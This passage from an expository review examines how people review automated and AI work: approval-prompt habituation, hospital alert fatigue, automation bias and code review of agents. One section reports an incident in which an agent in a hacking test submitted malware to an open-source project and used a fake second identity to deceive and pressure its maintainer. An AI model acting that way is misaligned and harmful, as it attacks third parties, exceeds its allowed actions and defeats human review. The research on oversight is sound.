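*L* > [(1 − *b*) × *R*] / [*b* × *H*].

If approving a harmful command is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and half of all commands are harmful, the threshold is 0.01, so the reviewer should refuse almost anything. If only one command in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold rises to about 10. An oddity that is five times as common among harmful commands as among harmless ones would justify refusal in the first case but not the second.

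Severity matters just as much. If the command could destroy a production database and do 10,000 times as much harm as a refusal, the threshold at one in 1,000 falls back to about 0.1. Herley's argument for ignoring warnings is therefore much weaker for a few high-stakes actions than for routine ones. But both kinds of action may appear in identical dialog boxes, and a reviewer who has stopped reading can't tell which threshold applies. Planted test cases can make harmful requests less rare for the reviewer.

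### Whether the findings apply to agents

Unlike browser warnings, which usually signal possible danger, an agent's prompts usually appear because the agent has reached its next step. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, while participants in the phone experiment saw about five warnings a day. If habituation grows with repetition and uneventful approvals, agent prompts should produce more of it than warnings do.

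The variety of commands may not keep people alert. In the phone experiment, the rejection rate fell by 32 points among students whose warnings always looked the same, even though the list of permissions changed from app to app. But habituation isn't inevitable, as clinicians' responses to some newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

The longest record of people reviewing agents' work comes from pull requests rather than approval prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews written over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 per review at the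 least experienced stage to 0.79 at the most experienced.

Between January and June 2025, the approval rate for agents' code rose while the rate for human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less.

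Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, so that evidence for habituation is weaker than it looks. All four agents with enough data to compare received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean longer queues, slower reading or a change in when agents submitted their work. A test for habituation would need to check whether experienced reviewers let through more known faults.

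*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than newer users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped reading individual requests and started watching the work as a whole. This would look like less supervision in an approval log, even if they caught more problems.

Showing people fewer prompts won't necessarily make them pay more attention to each one. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, yet people with those rules approved a larger share of the unwanted actions they saw. The rules also differed from per-action approval in other ways, and the experiment simulated only one day, which is a short time for habituation to develop or wear off.

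## What medication alerts show about irrelevant warnings

Hospitals have used computer warnings to catch prescribing mistakes since the 1990s, and clinicians dismiss most of these warnings. Researchers can learn more from these dismissals than from clicks on an approval prompt, because they can use the patient's record to judge whether the clinician was right.

### How a prescribing alert works

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The prescribing software checks the order against a list of drug pairs known to interact, finds a match and interrupts with a warning. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, these warnings describe the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping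 a drug. The doctor can change the order, or override the alert and go ahead with the order. Other alerts are passive, appearing as an icon or a flag that the doctor doesn't have to respond to.

Medication alerts differ from approval prompts in that software checks a person's decision, rather than the other way around. The doctor may know something the software doesn't, such as that the patient has safely taken the two drugs together for years. A developer who approves a command often knows less about it than the agent does, so dismissing a medication alert is more likely to reflect good judgement than approving a command without reading it.

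Like a browser warning, a medication alert appears only when a rule flags a possible problem. The closest equivalent in an agent workflow is a prompt triggered by an automated reviewer's objection. But medication alerts and ordinary approval prompts both interrupt busy people many times a day, usually over something harmless.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and whether they are right

Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert.

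| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Switch to a drug on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Switch because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Switch because of the patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

Clinicians were almost always right when they dismissed duplicate-drug alerts and almost always wrong when they dismissed kidney alerts. The overall override rate does not show this difference.

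These figures allow a rough estimate of the clinicians' catch rate. If the 60% applies to the same alerts as the 73.3%, then out of every 100 alerts, clinicians heeded 27, rightly overrode 44 and wrongly overrode 29. Even if all 27 heeded alerts deserved action, clinicians acted on only 27 of the 56 that did, or 48%.

Clinicians did far worse with the most serious alerts at an academic health centre that had just installed a new records system. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined about 16,000 interaction alerts there, of which clinicians overrode nearly 96%. The most severe alerts concerned drug combinations that the software was originally meant to block outright. Clinicians overrode 193 of these alerts, or 87%, and reviewers considered only one of those overrides appropriate. At best, clinicians heeded about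 28 of the 220 severe alerts that deserved it, or 13%. This is close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, though the match is a coincidence. The clinicians had medical training and real patients, so expertise and real stakes evidently don't guarantee a high catch rate.

The same research reports that 45.4% of overrides were appropriate overall, but this figure is too low because of how the overrides were sampled. The reviewers checked all 193 overrides of the most severe alerts but only 371 of the other 15,125, and they judged 68.7% of those 371 appropriate. Weighting each group by its size would raise the overall figure to about 68%.

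Edrees and colleagues also looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a medicine. Among patients who received the drug after an override, these injuries followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. The counts were small, roughly 20 and 9, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Because more than 90% of inappropriate overrides led to no detected injury, a doctor could ignore several important warnings before seeing any harm.

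Results vary widely between hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, or between 0% and 95% for interaction alerts alone. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the criteria for judging them.

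An override isn't always a sign of neglect either. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, the alerts improved care even though the log recorded an override. But the reason a doctor selects may not be the real one. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One said that nobody knows how to answer the alerts, "so you just choose something that makes sense".

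### Why so many alerts are irrelevant

Potentially dangerous drug combinations are common, but they rarely harm patients. *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) covers 1,186 admissions to three Australian hospitals that had no interaction alerts. In 70.1% of admissions, the patient received at least one potentially interacting combination. In 42.6%, the interaction was clinically relevant for that patient. An expert panel found harm in 11 admissions (0.9%).

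Software that warned about each of the 15,860 potential interactions would have interrupted staff more than 1,400 times for every patient harmed. Even staff who read every warning carefully would rightly have dismissed most of them.

Fixed rules also miss much of what makes a warning relevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers compared 382 alerts with the patients' records and considered only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts is probably higher.

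### Overload or desensitisation

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings when there are many and few are useful. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for it. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort through in the time they have. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people keep seeing it, similar to habituation to security warnings.

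If overload is the cause, clinicians would accept alerts less often when they have more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts. If desensitisation is the cause, they would accept a new alert often at first and then less and less over the following months.

The study covered three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders, for things such as vaccines and cancer screening, and roughly 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts could hardly fall further, so the reminders are the better test.

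Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they got per visit. This is a relative drop, so if clinicians who get three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, those who get four would accept about 14%, and those who get five about 10%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits made no difference, so the problem seemed to be the number of reminders and how often they were repeated, rather than how busy the clinician was.

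Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. After clinicians overrode a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. Presumably they had already made the decision, and the repeat gave them no reason to revisit it.

There was less evidence for desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new reminders, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. It probably dropped because more of these patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

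Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. These clinicians were also already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so they may have started ignoring alerts in general before the new reminders arrived. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite a 2012 study with the opposite result, in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

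The evidence for overload is also limited. It compares clinicians with each other, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload.

Clinicians may also learn how often an alert is worth acting on and respond about that often, which psychologists call probability matching. This would explain why clinicians pay less attention to repeated alerts and frequent reminders, even if they aren't tired or numb. The remedy would be to make a larger share of the alerts useful.

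The junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues described both overload and desensitisation. One compared dismissing alerts to "whack-a-mole", and others complained about the effort of interpreting them. Another said that a mistake had made them more careful, but that they became complacent again some time later. Many felt they could recognise familiar alerts at a glance and didn't consider this fatigue. The interviews suggest that the causes coexist, but can't show which one matters most.

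If desensitisation were the main problem, a hospital could change how its alerts look or retire the older ones. If the main problem is overload or low usefulness, it should send fewer uninformative alerts, and Ancker and colleagues suggest starting with repeats for the same patient. Similarly, a developer who has approved the same harmless test script five times today doesn't need a more noticeable prompt the sixth time. The software could skip the prompt, provided it can detect whether the script has changed since the last approval.

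### How alerts can help when clinicians dismiss most of them

Most evaluations of alerts are positive despite the high override rates. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 medication orders trigger 100 alerts, and 20 of those alerts concern dangerous orders that doctors should change. Doctors override 90 alerts and heed 10, including 8 of the 20 about dangerous orders. A study of overrides would report that doctors dismissed 90% of alerts, while a study that compared prescribing with and without alerts would find that alerts cut the number of dangerous orders that went ahead from 20 to 12.

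Approval prompts can help in the same way. A reviewer who blocks 13.6% of dangerous commands is better than no reviewer, as long as the company doesn't substitute the reviewer for stronger protection.

One hospital introduced pop-up alerts to stop doctors prescribing antimicrobial drugs together with medicines containing certain metals. *Impact of automated pop-up alerts on simultaneous prescriptions* reports that these combinations fell significantly, although many remained and doctors apparently often overrode the warnings. Some of the doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues valued even the alerts they quickly overrode, because these had made them think for a moment.

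The 58 positive results are weaker evidence than they appear. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Most of the studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria, and journals may be more likely to publish positive results. Counting studies also doesn't show how large the improvements were.

The type of alert also mattered. In studies where Bell and colleagues could isolate the effect of one type, allergy alerts improved prescribing in 4 of 4, alerts based on laboratory results in 9 of 11, and interaction alerts in only 5 of 10.

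Better prescribing doesn't necessarily reduce harm to patients. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies of interaction alerts, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing. The odds of the injuries they were meant to prevent fell by an estimated 14%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

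Holbrook and colleagues conclude that interaction alerts have no proven major benefit for patients, though the interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. Few risky drug combinations cause an injury, so even a large improvement in prescribing might prevent only a handful of injuries, and a trial would need a great many patients to detect so small a difference.

### What happened when hospitals ranked or removed alerts

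The original prescribing software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston interrupted doctors for every drug interaction on its list and required a reason for every override. The hospital then ranked the interactions by severity. After that, the software blocked the most severe combinations completely, still interrupted doctors for those of medium severity, and displayed the least severe as passive notices.

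In 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system with a much longer list of interactions. Every alert interrupted the doctor, and only a colour, an icon and a label distinguished severe alerts from minor ones. In March 2016 the hospital switched off the least severe alerts. The table gives the share of alerts that doctors accepted before and after each change.

| Change | Most severe | Medium severity |
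|---|---|---|
| Ranking introduced in the old system | 34% to 100% | 10% to 29% |
| Move to the commercial system | 100% to 8.4% | 29.3% to 7.5% |
| Least severe alerts switched off | 9.1% to 12.7% | 6.9% to 9.2% |

Doctors could not override the block, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure their attention. The medium-severity alerts are more informative because they interrupted doctors and required a reason both before and after the ranking, yet acceptance nearly tripled. Doctors apparently took these alerts more seriously once minor ones stopped appearing in the same form.

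The move to the commercial system increased interaction alerts from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, while overall acceptance fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.6 accepted alerts per 100 orders before the move and 0.7 after it. Doctors dismissed roughly seven times as many alerts after the move.

Doctors also became less likely to heed warnings about drug pairs that both systems flagged, so the longer list isn't the whole explanation. For ciprofloxacin and warfarin, acceptance fell from 31.7% to 17.9%. The old system had shown each alert when the doctor chose the drug and required a separate answer to each. The new one showed them together when the doctor signed the orders, and a single click could dismiss them all. An agent that collects its requests into one list with an "approve all" button would carry a similar risk.

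Switching off the least severe alerts halved the number of interaction alerts but had only a modest effect on how often doctors accepted the rest, perhaps partly because they still received many other medication alerts. The total fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Doctors may also have stopped trusting the system by then. The hospital did not measure whether any of these changes affected harm to patients.

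A randomised trial provides stronger evidence for showing only the alerts that matter. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) covered 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the number of high-risk combinations given fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

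Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. In the other four, the change added alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones, so the 12% combines two effects. *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (Bakker, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the same project, also reports better monitoring and shorter stays in intensive care. According to the thesis, 40% of the interactions assessed were not clinically relevant in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely.

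Clinicians elsewhere accepted targeted alerts far more often than the Boston doctors accepted interaction alerts in their commercial system. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of warnings about two blood thinners, clinicians changed 34.2% of the flagged prescriptions. They received fewer than two alerts each, on average, over nine months. Both groups received alerts, so the trial can't show how many prescriptions would have changed without them.

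Hospitals can also keep an alert but stop it from interrupting. The University of Iowa did this with a warning about medicines that had been on hold for more than 48 hours. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) reports that clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305 in six months. The interruptions had apparently achieved very little. The median hold lasted 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 hours after it, not a statistically significant difference, and staff did not report more safety problems.

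Some interruptions do work, though. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded far more often to interruptive alerts about helping patients stop smoking than to passive ones, and it advised against switching the interruptions off. A hospital therefore needs to test each alert before removing it. Its override rate isn't a sufficient test, as the contrast between duplicate-drug and kidney alerts shows.

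*Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025), from the American Medical Informatics Association, recommends limiting drug interaction alerts to severe risks and removing several kinds of duplicate alert. Hospitals can decide in advance which alerts to remove because the same drug pairs recur in thousands of patients. The risk of an agent's command is harder to judge in advance, since the same delete command may be harmless in a test folder and disastrous in a live database.

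## How people review work that an AI has already done

Clinicians who get a medication alert reconsider their own decision. Someone reviewing an agent's finished work, such as a tidied database or new code, starts from the agent's answer instead, and may read it carefully and still approve something that is wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It can affect even attentive first-time users, unlike habituation, which makes people stop looking because they have seen the same prompt too often.

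Suppose the sales manager's agent has cleaned a copy of the customer database and reports that it removed 4,200 inactive accounts. The manager sets aside half an hour to check the result, but starts with the agent's list and looks for mistakes in it rather than working out which customers should go. Psychologists call this anchoring. Without noticing, the manager has adopted the agent's definition of an inactive account as one with no orders since 2022.

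The manager then opens 20 of the deleted accounts and finds no recent orders in any of them. The agent chose accounts to delete because they had no recent orders, so the manager would have found the same thing whether or not that rule was sensible. Finally, the manager counts the remaining rows, sees that the total matches the agent's report, and signs off. After half an hour, the manager feels that they have checked the work, but none of these steps could have revealed the deleted customers who have paid for support until 2028. A single search for deleted accounts with a live contract would have found them all.

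An experimenter can separate automation bias from habituation by giving some people the machine's answer and others the same case without it. If people shown a wrong answer do worse than the others on the first case, habituation can't be the reason.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on pilots and other operators of automated systems. People sometimes miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out, and sometimes follow the machine's advice when other information contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both errors happen because people tend to give less attention to whatever the machine is handling, especially when they have other work to do. They conclude that both experts and novices make these errors, and that training and instructions don't prevent them.

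### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly.

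| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The drop includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and whatever the radiologists gained from correct ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did compare AI advice with a baseline. Correct advice greatly improved people's decisions, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than the baseline.

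*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, if they wished. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it, and those with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

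The trial was small and used invented cases. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have done better without AI, or how much worse they might have done without the course. But the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't remove the bias.

Reviewers can also reach the right judgement and then act against it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors read breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees graded the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. Checking only their grades would have missed these errors. The opposite combination, a wrong grade with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

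### Nurses who check each other's work

A reviewer can anchor on another person's answer in the same way. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In an informed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for instance by naming the drug.

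Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. The hospital's written policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses and explained step by step how to do one.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Informed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A record of completed checks would have shown more than 90% compliance. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, also warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive.

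The checks had no clear benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. The count is high because it includes any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which adds up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

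For the other 1,577 doses, checks were optional, and nurses asked for one on 416. Those 416 had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the difference remained after adjustment. Less experienced nurses asked more often, so perhaps a check helps more when a nurse requests it because they are unsure. Nurses also asked more often when they weren't doing two things at once, so calmer conditions may account for some of the benefit.

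With only 36 independent checks, the observers couldn't tell whether independence makes a difference. Researchers could tell from a randomised simulation reported in 2026, in which 82 nurses worked through two-hour sessions with errors planted among the medicines. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%.

This is less than two independent checks should achieve. If each nurse independently caught 66.3% of errors, the pair would miss 33.7% of 33.7%, or about 11%, and catch 89%. Some errors were probably hard for anyone to see, but nurses also seem to have relied on their partners, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers, and they gained nothing overall from working in pairs. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors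 alone and 82.5% in pairs. Adding a second approver to an agent's work may therefore make the first one less careful.

### Signing off in bulk at Cigna

An informed check takes at least a few minutes. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna would not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches.

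Cigna replied that the software was simple code-matching rather than AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. The company also said the software didn't deny anyone care, because Cigna used it on claims for treatment that patients had already received. Patients sued in federal court in California that year. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to proceed.

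The Cigna denials are better described as rubber-stamping than as automation bias, because a reviewer has to at least glance at a case for anchoring to occur. The 1.2 seconds spent on each case is enough to show this, since nobody can compare a claim with a patient's record that quickly. But a longer review wouldn't prove that a doctor had examined anything relevant, as experiments with programmers show.

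### Testing code without testing the part that fails

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that the supplied checks didn't expose. The researchers also recorded what participants did before approving the code.

One task was to write a function that totals a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this. To find the error, a participant would have to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance wasn't zero. The table gives the number of tasks in which participants reached each stage.

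| Stage | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond what was required | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without a targeted test. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 tasks they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, the evidence of the fault was on the screen, but the participant didn't understand what it meant. According to the paper's conclusion, participants "never produced" the revealing evidence, but by the paper's own count they did in about half of the tasks.

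Participants' confidence was little help in telling good reviews from bad ones. In the first half of the session, it averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale for faults they fixed and 4.12 for faults they missed. In the second half, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. People who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking.

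### Displays that make people more confident

Better displays might help reviewers find the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows a running log of its steps with screenshots.

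In the first study, people used the ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but they still didn't arrive at the right figure.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the log. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, although the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". A flowchart shows people a plan they can agree with but hides mistakes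 in carrying it out, such as reading the wrong price on a website.

In the third study, the log included the list, with a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met and links to the relevant screenshots. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new log, compared with 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new log and 73% with the ordinary one, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new log and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

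Based on the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers they judged with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had rejected when using the old log. People were faster and more confident with the new display, but they didn't catch any more errors. The study was so small that both the time saving and the rise in confidence are uncertain.

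Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may explain the extra confidence. They wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. A display based on an agent's account of its work can help people navigate that work, but it can't show them that the account is wrong.

### How developers review agents' code at work

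*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most used coding agents daily. The developers described checking finished code much more than watching the agent run, and they relied on several shortcuts.

Many developers judged the code by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Many also treated passing tests, including ones the agent had written, as proof that the code was right. Others skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd. Developers tended to trust the agent when the code used a library or language they didn't know. One had released a feature written in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit".

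He couldn't have recognised a subtle mistake in Go, though he was neither careless nor habituated. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to AI as its output became harder to verify. Coding agents make this worse because they let people produce code they couldn't have written and so may not be able to judge.

The shortcuts are sometimes reasonable. A developer building a throwaway prototype may have no reason to read the code, and several said they let agents run freely on such work. They were stricter on shared systems. One approved every line because his colleagues would make decisions that relied on him understanding the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent writes. Developers also told the researchers that they had to review the whole change again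 after each correction, in case the agent had altered something else.

The interviews can't show how many faults these shortcuts let through, and agents have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. But the shortcuts offer another explanation for Yu and colleagues' finding that experienced reviewers approved more of the agents' code in pull requests and commented less. The reviewers may have switched from reading the code to reading the test results.

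### A malicious pull request that people refused

In July 2026, a human review stopped an agent that was trying to get past it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a hacking challenge with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

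Reuters (2026) later identified the person who had raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 rejected internship applications. He posted a warning that the pull request contained hidden malware. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree with itself. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which supported his suspicion, and he did not withdraw the warning. The project's creator rejected the code "for security reasons".

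Demir's role makes the success look more fragile, because he wasn't an assigned reviewer and came across the project by chance. Without him, the maintainer would have had a detailed explanation from the author and apparently independent support from a second engineer, which is the most misleading form of the informed double-check. It is impossible to know whether the maintainer would have found the malware anyway.

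AISI credits human review and good security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. In response, AISI is restricting internet access in its tests and building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, rather than adding human reviewers.

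### What separates reviews that work from those that do not

Reviewers do better when they can compare the AI's work with something the AI didn't produce. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists used assessments written by the medical AI system AMIE. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists identified most of the fabrications, and their assessments with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall. In one example, AMIE reported a feature of a heart scan that the scan report didn't mention, which a cardiologist with the report open can see at once. Because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it excludes any fabrications they missed.

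A person reviewing an agent's code often has to create something to compare it against. One of Dissanayake's participants noticed that the supplied example didn't cover a requirement about upper- and lower-case letters, so he tested it himself, and the code failed. He had started from the requirements and looked for what nobody had tested yet. Requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's also gives them an independent starting point.

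Reviewers who know the subject better also fix more faults. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so subject knowledge seems to help more than experience with the tool.

But experts may also reject good work. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, reports that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found people too reluctant to follow it, with experts the most reluctant. A doctor can harm a patient by overruling a correct diagnosis as well as by accepting a wrong one.

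Reviewers also do better when they expect mistakes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined radiologists who gave a second opinion on mammograms first read by either an AI or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI, so the second readers evidently didn't defer to it. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did and the second readers didn't correct enough of them.

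Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first half and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their own results. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more of their checks addressed the task's actual risks, and they interpreted the results of those checks better. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

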